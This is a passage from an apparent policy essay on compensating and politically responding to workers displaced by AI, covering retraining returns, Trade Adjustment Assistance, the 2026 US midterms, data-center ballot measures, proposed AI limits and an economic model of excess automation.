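where δ is the yearly rise in earnings, N is the number of years it lasts, r is the discount rate and C is the cost, including lost pay. Suppose a $10,000 course raises earnings by $2,000 a year, and r is 2%. A 30-year-old with 35 working years left gains about $40,000. A 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700.

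If AI makes the new skill worthless after five years, the same course leaves both workers about $600 worse off, regardless of age, because neither will have retired by then. A displaced claims analyst choosing a course therefore has to guess how long employers will pay for what it teaches, and she has less information than the companies building AI systems.

Recent data suggest that moving to occupations less exposed to AI has been the better choice. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only help with their job search. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because more of them moved into less exposed occupations.

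The first version of the study, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general training. Even so, it estimated that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations could raise their pay by moving into more AI-intensive work. Most of the good results came from years when employers were short of staff, and the trainees had fairly low incomes, so the results may be a poor guide to how a laid-off financial analyst would fare in a recession. The Goldman Sachs study of earlier technologies also found that workers who retrained did somewhat better.

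### Who would miss out under the old rules

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered some office workers. In 2012, for example, a union won benefits for people T-Mobile had laid off at seven American call centres. A claims analyst whose insurer moved her job to Manila could have qualified for training, but one whose insurer gave her job to an AI system could not, even though she lost the same salary.

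Extending the programme to AI would require proof that AI caused each layoff. Investigators already found it hard to separate the effects of trade and automation at the same plant. An insurer might install AI software, lose a contract and reorganise a department in the same year, making it hard to tell which of these caused a layoff. Some employers also exaggerate AI's role, and others would have reasons to hide it.

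The pay limits would exclude many professionals. An analyst whose salary falls from $100,000 to $70,000 would get no wage insurance because her new salary is above $50,000. Workers under age 50 would also get none.

People who were never hired are harder to cover with these programmes. A graduate who can't find a first job has no previous salary to use as w₀ in the wage insurance formula. Training could still help, but a programme that requires a layoff would exclude such graduates. This gap is serious because the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is weaker hiring of young people.

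The Century Foundation has proposed replacing case-by-case proof with a government list of occupations that automation affects. Anyone who permanently lost a job in a listed occupation could apply. Some applicants would have lost their jobs for reasons other than automation, but that is probably a smaller problem than making laid-off workers wait months for an investigation. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* goes further by proposing stronger support after a job loss "for any reason".

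### A programme closed to new workers

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) currently can't help people who lost their jobs after 30 June 2022. Its legal authority ended on 1 July 2022, and the U.S. Department of Labor can't accept new petitions or decide old ones. People who lost their jobs by 30 June 2022 can still receive help only if the department had already approved them. In March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were still undecided, according to the department's fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025).

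According to LegiPlex's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill from April 2025 would revive the programme until the end of 2031. Representative Linda Sánchez introduced a broader House bill in March 2026 that would also cover teleworkers and agency staff. congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists no progress since then. Both bills concern trade, so neither would help workers displaced by AI.

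### Did the aid change votes?

Compensation seems to have softened the political reaction to trade in some ways, though one study found that it backfired. Margalit (2011) found in *Costly Jobs* that job losses caused by foreign competition lost the president more votes than other job losses did. Between 2000 and 2004, the loss of votes was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for aid. Margalit estimates that trade-related job losses reduced President Bush's 2004 vote share by about 0.2 percentage points nationally, but by more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties, according to a summary by Good Authority.

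Studies of the 2016 election found similar results. *Trump and trade* links TAA benefits to lower support for Donald Trump, who campaigned against globalisation. *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?* (2021) found larger shifts towards him where the programme had responded least to local need. But places that get more aid may also have stronger unions or better-run local offices, which could themselves affect votes.

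Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, have better evidence of cause and effect. Like Hyman, they used differences between investigators, in this case differences in speed. The law required a decision within 40 days, but the average in 2009 was 153. A slow investigator could take about 120 days longer than a fast one. Trump gained more votes in 2016 in counties whose petitions happened to go to slower investigators, especially where unions were strong and news of the delays could spread. Union members in those places also trusted the government less, while other residents' views didn't change detectably.

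*The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* measured demands for restriction more directly than votes for a candidate can, using requests for trade protection such as antidumping duties, which are taxes on unfairly cheap imports. Counties with a history of successful TAA petitions made fewer requests, even after the researchers accounted for the size of the trade shock. The same was true within the steel industry, which often requests such duties.

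Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, argue that aid can also hurt the government that provides it, because voters learn from it how much harm trade has done. They studied access to Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) between 1990 and 2007. Suppose 500 laid-off workers in a county of 10,000 voters receive aid, and 60 who would have voted against the government no longer do. If news of the aid turns 1% of the other 9,500 voters against the government, it loses 95 votes, for a net loss of 35.

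This conflicts with Margalit's result, since both concern votes for incumbents, and the evidence doesn't settle which effect is usually larger. The risk could be greater with AI because many displaced workers may not know whether AI, offshoring or poor management cost them their jobs. A programme that certified AI as the cause would give them an official answer, and might strengthen the demand for restriction it was meant to weaken. Support after any job loss would avoid this because nobody would have to name a cause.

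TAA was also too small to show what generous compensation could do. It spent $441 million on 21,286 people in 2021, and it had paid out very little extra in places hit by Chinese imports. This modest aid did not prevent a backlash against trade, but a much larger programme might have.

### Proposals aimed at AI

Most of the recent American proposals would expand support for everyone who loses a job. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced a bill to set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. That trigger suits a deep recession, but if AI moved a million office workers into worse jobs, unemployment might hardly rise, and the extra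 weeks would never become available.

Wage insurance would help more in that case. The economist Robert Litan, who was already proposing it in the 1980s, sets out a costed plan for a related idea in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026). At TAA's average cost per eligible worker, covering 1.5 million displaced people a year would cost about $4.5 billion a year before any savings. Raising the pay limits to include professionals would cost more.

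Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This could help displaced office workers organise, since few belong to a union and many live far from others in the same position. Workers who met through such a scheme could then use it to campaign for limits on AI, the opposite of what the compensation argument predicts.

Other bills would make AI companies pay. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax the industry to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for training and a stronger safety net, according to statements of support for the bill (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in August 2026 that would respond to mass unemployment by taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The money would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure,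 child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). These jobs could also help graduates who had not found work, although many would have expected very different careers.

Public ownership is another way to share the gains. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock to create a national wealth fund, and that in June 2026 President Trump was preparing to discuss government stakes with the companies' leaders.

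Whether a fund would compensate displaced workers depends on who received the money. If it held $1 trillion in shares and paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $40 billion annually. Split equally among about 265 million American adults, that would be roughly $150 each, which would do little for a claims analyst whose salary has fallen by $23,000. If only the 1.5 million displaced workers were paid, each would get nearly $27,000. Equal payments to all adults, however, would also reach people whom AI had harmed without displacing them, such as analysts with smaller raises, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused their loss.

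A tax on AI also raises the cost of using it, so it can mildly restrict its use even if the tax is meant to fund compensation. The effect might be small. If an insurer can spend $20,000 a year on AI to do the work of an analyst who earns $68,000, a 10% tax raises the cost to $22,000, and replacing the analyst still saves the insurer $46,000 a year.

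## From public anger to limits on AI

Displaced workers who get little compensation may ask the government to limit AI instead. Their demand will produce a working law only if enough voters care about the issue (salience), someone organises them, a party takes up the cause, a legislature acts, and an agency enforces the result. The claims analyst may want AI banned from insurance, but she will not get an effective ban if any of these steps fails.

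### Votes, money and organisation

Chakravorti expects professionals to succeed where factory workers failed. Professionals do have an advantage in turnout. In Census Bureau surveys of presidential elections, turnout is roughly 20 percentage points higher among citizens with a bachelor's degree than among those whose education ended with high school. But many clerks have no degree, and people who lose their jobs often stop voting.

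Office workers also have more money to give, though little of the money in AI politics seems to come from displaced office workers. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million spent in the 2026 midterm elections by political groups that want AI regulated. Their backers include technology workers, a teachers' union and a professors' association. Anthropic gave $40 million, by far the largest gift Gage lists for these groups.

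Factory workers had stronger unions. About 15% of American manufacturing workers belonged to one in 2000, compared with around 1% of finance and insurance workers today, although teachers and other public employees are much more unionised. Even so, unions couldn't stop the China shock. They lobbied against the 2000 bill that made low American tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and most House Democrats voted against it, but it passed by 237 votes to 197.

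Therapists, doctors and lawyers need a licence, which gives them a defence that factory workers never had. A legislature can keep AI out of their work by reserving tasks for licence holders. Illinois did this in August 2025 when it barred AI from providing therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers. Most programmers, marketing staff and customer service workers don't need a licence, and these are the occupations where AI seems to have reduced employment so far.

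Office workers are also at a political disadvantage because they are more geographically dispersed. If 5,000 furniture workers in one congressional district lose their jobs, their representative will hear about it from families, shopkeepers and mayors. The same number of laid-off claims analysts spread across 50 districts would be an average of only 100 per district, among about 760,000 residents. Members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports were more likely to vote for protectionist trade bills, but scattered analysts would find it harder to get the same response.

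### What legislators say about AI and work

Most legislators who talk about AI and jobs want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Germany, India and Brazil, from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 that matched. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that linked AI to work, and to record whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and what response the speaker wanted.

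The model received the text of each speech but not the speaker's party. The model and a researcher agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement with a second researcher was 85.8% on 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Largest topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping firms and the state adopt AI | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
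| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and the media (36.1%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support (64.0%) |

Safeguards against job loss make up 27.2% of the regulation category, or about 6% of all responses. Protection for copyright, creative work and the media comes up more often. This is some evidence for Chakravorti's point about media access, since writers, artists and journalists are white-collar workers who know how to make themselves heard. However, copyright rules don't help other white-collar workers, such as claims analysts.

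Parties disagree most about whether AI threatens workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, about 90% of those from the radical left presented AI as a threat, while 80% to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. Some speeches could count as both. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned towards adoption. Only the radical left mainly called for restriction, while the Greens were evenly split.

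Radical right parties mostly promote AI, even though workers exposed to robots have tended to move towards these parties. Chueri and Törnberg think this is because the parties are comfortable talking about national strength and falling behind rivals, but much less comfortable with workplace regulation. If so, a displaced worker who votes for the radical right in anger could be supporting a party that wants faster automation.

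That could change quickly. In the United States, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon are already both hostile to AI. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, presents this as a sign of a growing backlash with "strange bedfellows".

AI's effect on work is still a minor topic in parliaments. It came up in about 0.2% of speeches in 2023 and 0.6% in early 2026. The study that produced these figures ends before the 2026 American midterm campaign and most of that year's AI layoffs. It found that governing parties were keener on AI adoption than opposition parties, which suggests that a party demanding limits in opposition may soften its position once it has to manage an economy. However, the study compares different parties and doesn't track any one party as it moves from opposition into government.

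### Did AI decide the 2026 midterms?

The November 2026 midterm elections were the first big test of AI as a campaign issue in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue and reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters link to data centers, and children's use of chatbots.

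Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for federal office or governor, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). This spending suggests that their campaigns expected voters to care about the subject.

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026) disagrees in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. He thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, though he expects the election result to change AI policy a great deal.

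Polls seem to support both sides. Before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

The two questions measure different things. When a pollster asks for one issue, voters have to choose between AI, prices, health care and every other issue. When the pollster asks whether AI mattered, a voter who cares mainly about the cost of living can say yes because of an electricity bill. Hashim and colleagues think AI mostly mattered indirectly, by adding to worries about jobs, bills and corruption. The 56% figure therefore shows that many voters connected AI with something they cared about, but not that they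 would have voted differently without it.

Groups funded by AI investors and executives spent $27.9 million on campaigns, according to Gage, and their main network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. One populist group, Tomorrow Together, opposed six candidates it considered too close to the industry, and another, Guardrails Alliance, opposed five. All of these candidates lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

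The Anthropic-funded network's results are more informative because it backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. If support for AI regulation had been winning many votes by itself, more of those Republicans should have won.

Politicians may still act as if AI had decided these races. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after seeing its candidates lose. That would make regulation easier to pass, even if members have misread the reason for the losses.

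### Power bills, land and children

The industry's clearest defeats were local and had little to do with office jobs. Voters in ten states voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, Teale (2026) takes this as a sign of broad opposition to having the buildings nearby. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centers outright and others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts.

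News reports give similar reasons for voters' opposition to data centers. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) lists water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. Trapnell mentions jobs mainly as a reason to accept a data center, because building and running one creates some.

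This supports Yglesias's view that people are objecting to a data center near their home rather than to AI itself. The measures also reached the ballot in places where opponents had already organised, so they aren't a random sample of American towns. But in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers, far more people than could live near one. Cameron reports that fears about employment also contribute to the wider opposition to AI. Nobody has established how many of the people voting against a data center were thinking of their own job.

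The motive matters because each grievance leads to a different law. Anger about electricity bills can lead to a rule that makes data centers pay for their own power lines. Anger about land can lead to zoning restrictions, and worry about children can lead to age limits for chatbots. Even if a government met all three demands, an insurer could still replace its claims analysts with AI.

### What each kind of limit would do

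Proposals called "AI regulation" differ greatly in how they would affect AI development and jobs. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Limit | Example | Effect on AI development | Effect on job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff reporting | Senate bill, introduced November 2025 | None directly | Makes losses visible |
| Tax on automation | House bill to tax tokens, introduced August 2026 | Reduces AI companies' sales | Depends on the rate |
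| Bar on AI in licensed work | Illinois therapy law, passed August 2025 | Closes a small market | Protects licence holders |
| Data-center limits | 40 local votes; federal moratorium bill of 2026 | Restricts computing power | Indirect, through the price of AI |
| Rules for frontier models | House FRONTIER Act, introduced; EU AI Act, in force | Can delay or block the strongest models | None from models already on sale |

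The layoff bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require large companies to tell the Labor Department how many workers they had dismissed and how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI. The figures on unfilled positions would be the first official count of hiring lost to AI, the problem graduates face. The reports would not limit the use of AI, but an official count could strengthen later demands for limits.

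Data-center limits could slow AI the most, because companies need computing power to train and run AI models. Chueri and Törnberg note that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. But a town's ban covers only that town, and an insurer in Ohio can run its claims software in a data center in another state. Its analysts benefit only if shortages make AI much more expensive everywhere.

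Rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models, have the best prospects in Congress. The FRONTIER Act comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim expects a stronger bill to pass in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver those rules.

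Bills to limit AI face several obstacles. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats have 55 Senate seats, so they need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a debate. President Trump could veto a bill that passes, and Democrats are 34 House seats and 12 Senate seats short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect divisions because very different kinds of Democrats won.

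Agencies that answer to Trump until January 2029 would then handle enforcement. Congress can investigate without his consent, and its hearings can embarrass a company, but they can't restrict what it does. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts that AI and data centers will feature prominently in congressional inquiries.

The European Union is further ahead. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, The Next Web reported that month. These powers don't let the Commission stop an employer from replacing staff with a model that complies with the rules. Green and left members of parliament in Europe have also pressed for human oversight when software makes decisions about workers. That would help workers monitored or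 dismissed by an algorithm, but it wouldn't preserve jobs whose tasks AI has taken over.

### Rules that rest on safety

Dario Amodei, the head of an AI company, has offered the most detailed recent plan to slow AI, and he argues for it mainly on the basis of AI's dangers rather than its effect on jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

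This plan would not bring back the claims analyst's job, because the software that replaced her already exists. It could delay job losses among people whose work only future models can do, such as senior lawyers, but by months rather than decades. People who want to slow AI to protect office work and people who want to slow it to prevent a catastrophe could support the same bill, but only the second group would get much of what they wanted.

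David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. For instance, a large laboratory can afford a department of evaluators, while a new competitor may not be able to. Anthropic's $40 million gift gives critics a reason to scrutinize its motives. But the proposed power to block training and the waiting period would also bind Anthropic, and they would restrict the leading company most. The charge is more convincing against expensive paperwork required of every developer than against rules that apply only to the strongest models.

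### The AI Layoff Trap

There is also an economic case for limits that doesn't depend on catastrophe or sympathy for workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competing firms may replace so many workers that their own profits fall.

A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms. In their model every firm foresees this and automates anyway, because it gains by doing so whatever its rivals do. The sales that all firms together lose for each job automated are

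ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the worker's pay and λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products. The key parameter is η, the share of lost income that displaced workers regain through new jobs or benefits.

If automating one job reduces the total sales of N equal firms by ℓ, the firm that automates it bears only ℓ/N of that loss. If AI saves s per job, each firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into one more job reaches s − ℓ/N. Firms that jointly maximised their total profit would stop sooner, when that cost reached s − ℓ.

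Suppose a job pays $100,000 and AI can do it for $30,000, so s is $70,000. Workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Fitting AI in costs almost nothing for the easiest job and rises steadily to $100,000 for the hardest. If there are so many firms that each can ignore its own effect on sales, they automate 70% of jobs. The best rate for them jointly depends on η:

| Share of income regained (η) | Sales lost per job automated | Jobs firms automate | Best rate for firms jointly |
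|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $35,000 | 70% | 35% |
| 0.75 | $12,500 | 70% | 57.5% |
| 1.00 | $0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1.10 | −$5,000 | 70% | 75% |

The first row uses the paper's illustrative values, and firms automate twice as much as is good for them. The second row is close to the long-run earnings loss of about 25% among displaced workers in Pennsylvania, and the excess automation is much smaller. When displaced workers regain all their lost earnings, the excess disappears. When they move into better-paid jobs, each firm's automation creates customers for its rivals, and firms automate too little. A monopolist always chooses the best rate for itself because it has no rivals to share the lost or gained sales.

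Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount of sales other firms lose because of it, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is about $35,000 in the first row and $12,500 in the second, or 117% and 42% of what the AI costs. A 10% tax would correct only a small part of the problem. Wage insurance also helps in the model because it raises η, but equal payments to everybody don't change any firm's decision. If η were above 1, the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

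The argument holds only if workers spend a large share of their income on the products of the firms that dismiss them. A share of half is plausible for a big part of the economy but not for a single industry. Laid-off claims analysts buy very little insurance, so insurers have no selfish reason to ask for a tax on themselves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that in a real economy the lost spending spreads to other sectors, which makes the total harm larger. That may be true, but then the harm falls on firms that are not doing the automating, and they may never notice the cause.

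The basic model also leaves out some benefits. Firms produce as much as before and sell it at lower prices, but the model counts only money incomes, so it ignores what buyers gain. It assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits this way, the excess automation shrinks. The model also doesn't include interest rate cuts, which a central bank could use to support spending.

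The best evidence for the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement hasn't reached the necessary scale, and they present the trap as a weakness in the economy that could matter later. For now, it is a reason to watch η closely but a weak basis for a large tax.

### What holds limits back

Competition with China is the industry's most useful argument, because it appeals to people who have no stake in AI companies. According to Gage, the industry's political network believes that regulation helps China and that one federal law should override the states' rules. The argument is strongest against limits on frontier models and data centers, because these could slow American laboratories while Chinese ones continued. It is weaker against a rule on how American insurers process claims, since the rule wouldn't cause them to lose customers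 to Chinese insurers. A tax on automation falls in between. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if only one country adopted the tax, firms could move the automated work abroad.

The industry can also keep campaigning for a while even if it loses elections. Its main network ended the 2026 campaign with more than $20 million unspent and plans to fight again in 2028, according to Gage. Displaced workers can't easily sustain a campaign that may take years. Someone who has found a hotel job after seven months of searching has little time or money for it, and some of her former colleagues will have moved on.

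Investors will resist limits that threaten growth. Irwin and colleagues report that technology shares fell after the election because investors feared that data-center construction would slow. Many office workers own such shares through their retirement savings, so a limit that protects an accountant's salary could reduce her pension. Few furniture workers faced this conflict, because few owned part of the Chinese factories that replaced them.

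Consumers also lose from limits on AI, and most of them will never have been displaced. Lower prices and better services may benefit each person only slightly, but they reach a huge number of people, as cheap imports did.

Limits on AI could also weaken public demand for further limits. Cameron describes a scenario from the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which regulation and public scepticism slow the spread of AI enough to keep its effects on jobs manageable. Fewer people would then lose work, and the anger that led to the first rules might fade before Congress passed any more.

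### How long tariffs took

American workers waited more than 16 years for broad protection from Chinese imports. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and the United States first imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018. It took narrower measures in between, such as President Obama's 2009 tariff on Chinese tyres. By 2018, most of the affected factory jobs had been gone for a decade.

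The delay had several causes. Shoppers and importers gained from trade, the leaders of both parties largely supported it, and the shift in House elections didn't appear until 2010. Policy changed only after a candidate who rejected his own party's position on trade won the presidency. A grievance can evidently last long enough to change policy, but by then many of the people who suffered most will have retired.

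The early steps have gone much faster with AI. Voters approved dozens of limits on data centers within four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before any wave of AI layoffs. But those votes were about power, water and land. If limits meant to protect office jobs took as long as the tariffs did, counting from that release, they would arrive in 2039.

Limits on AI could follow job losses sooner than the tariffs did if AI displaces people faster than imports did, since the anger would build in fewer years. They could also take longer. Trump imposed the 2018 tariffs under a 1974 trade law, without a new vote in Congress. No president has a similar power to tax American employers for using AI, so Congress would have to pass that kind of limit first.
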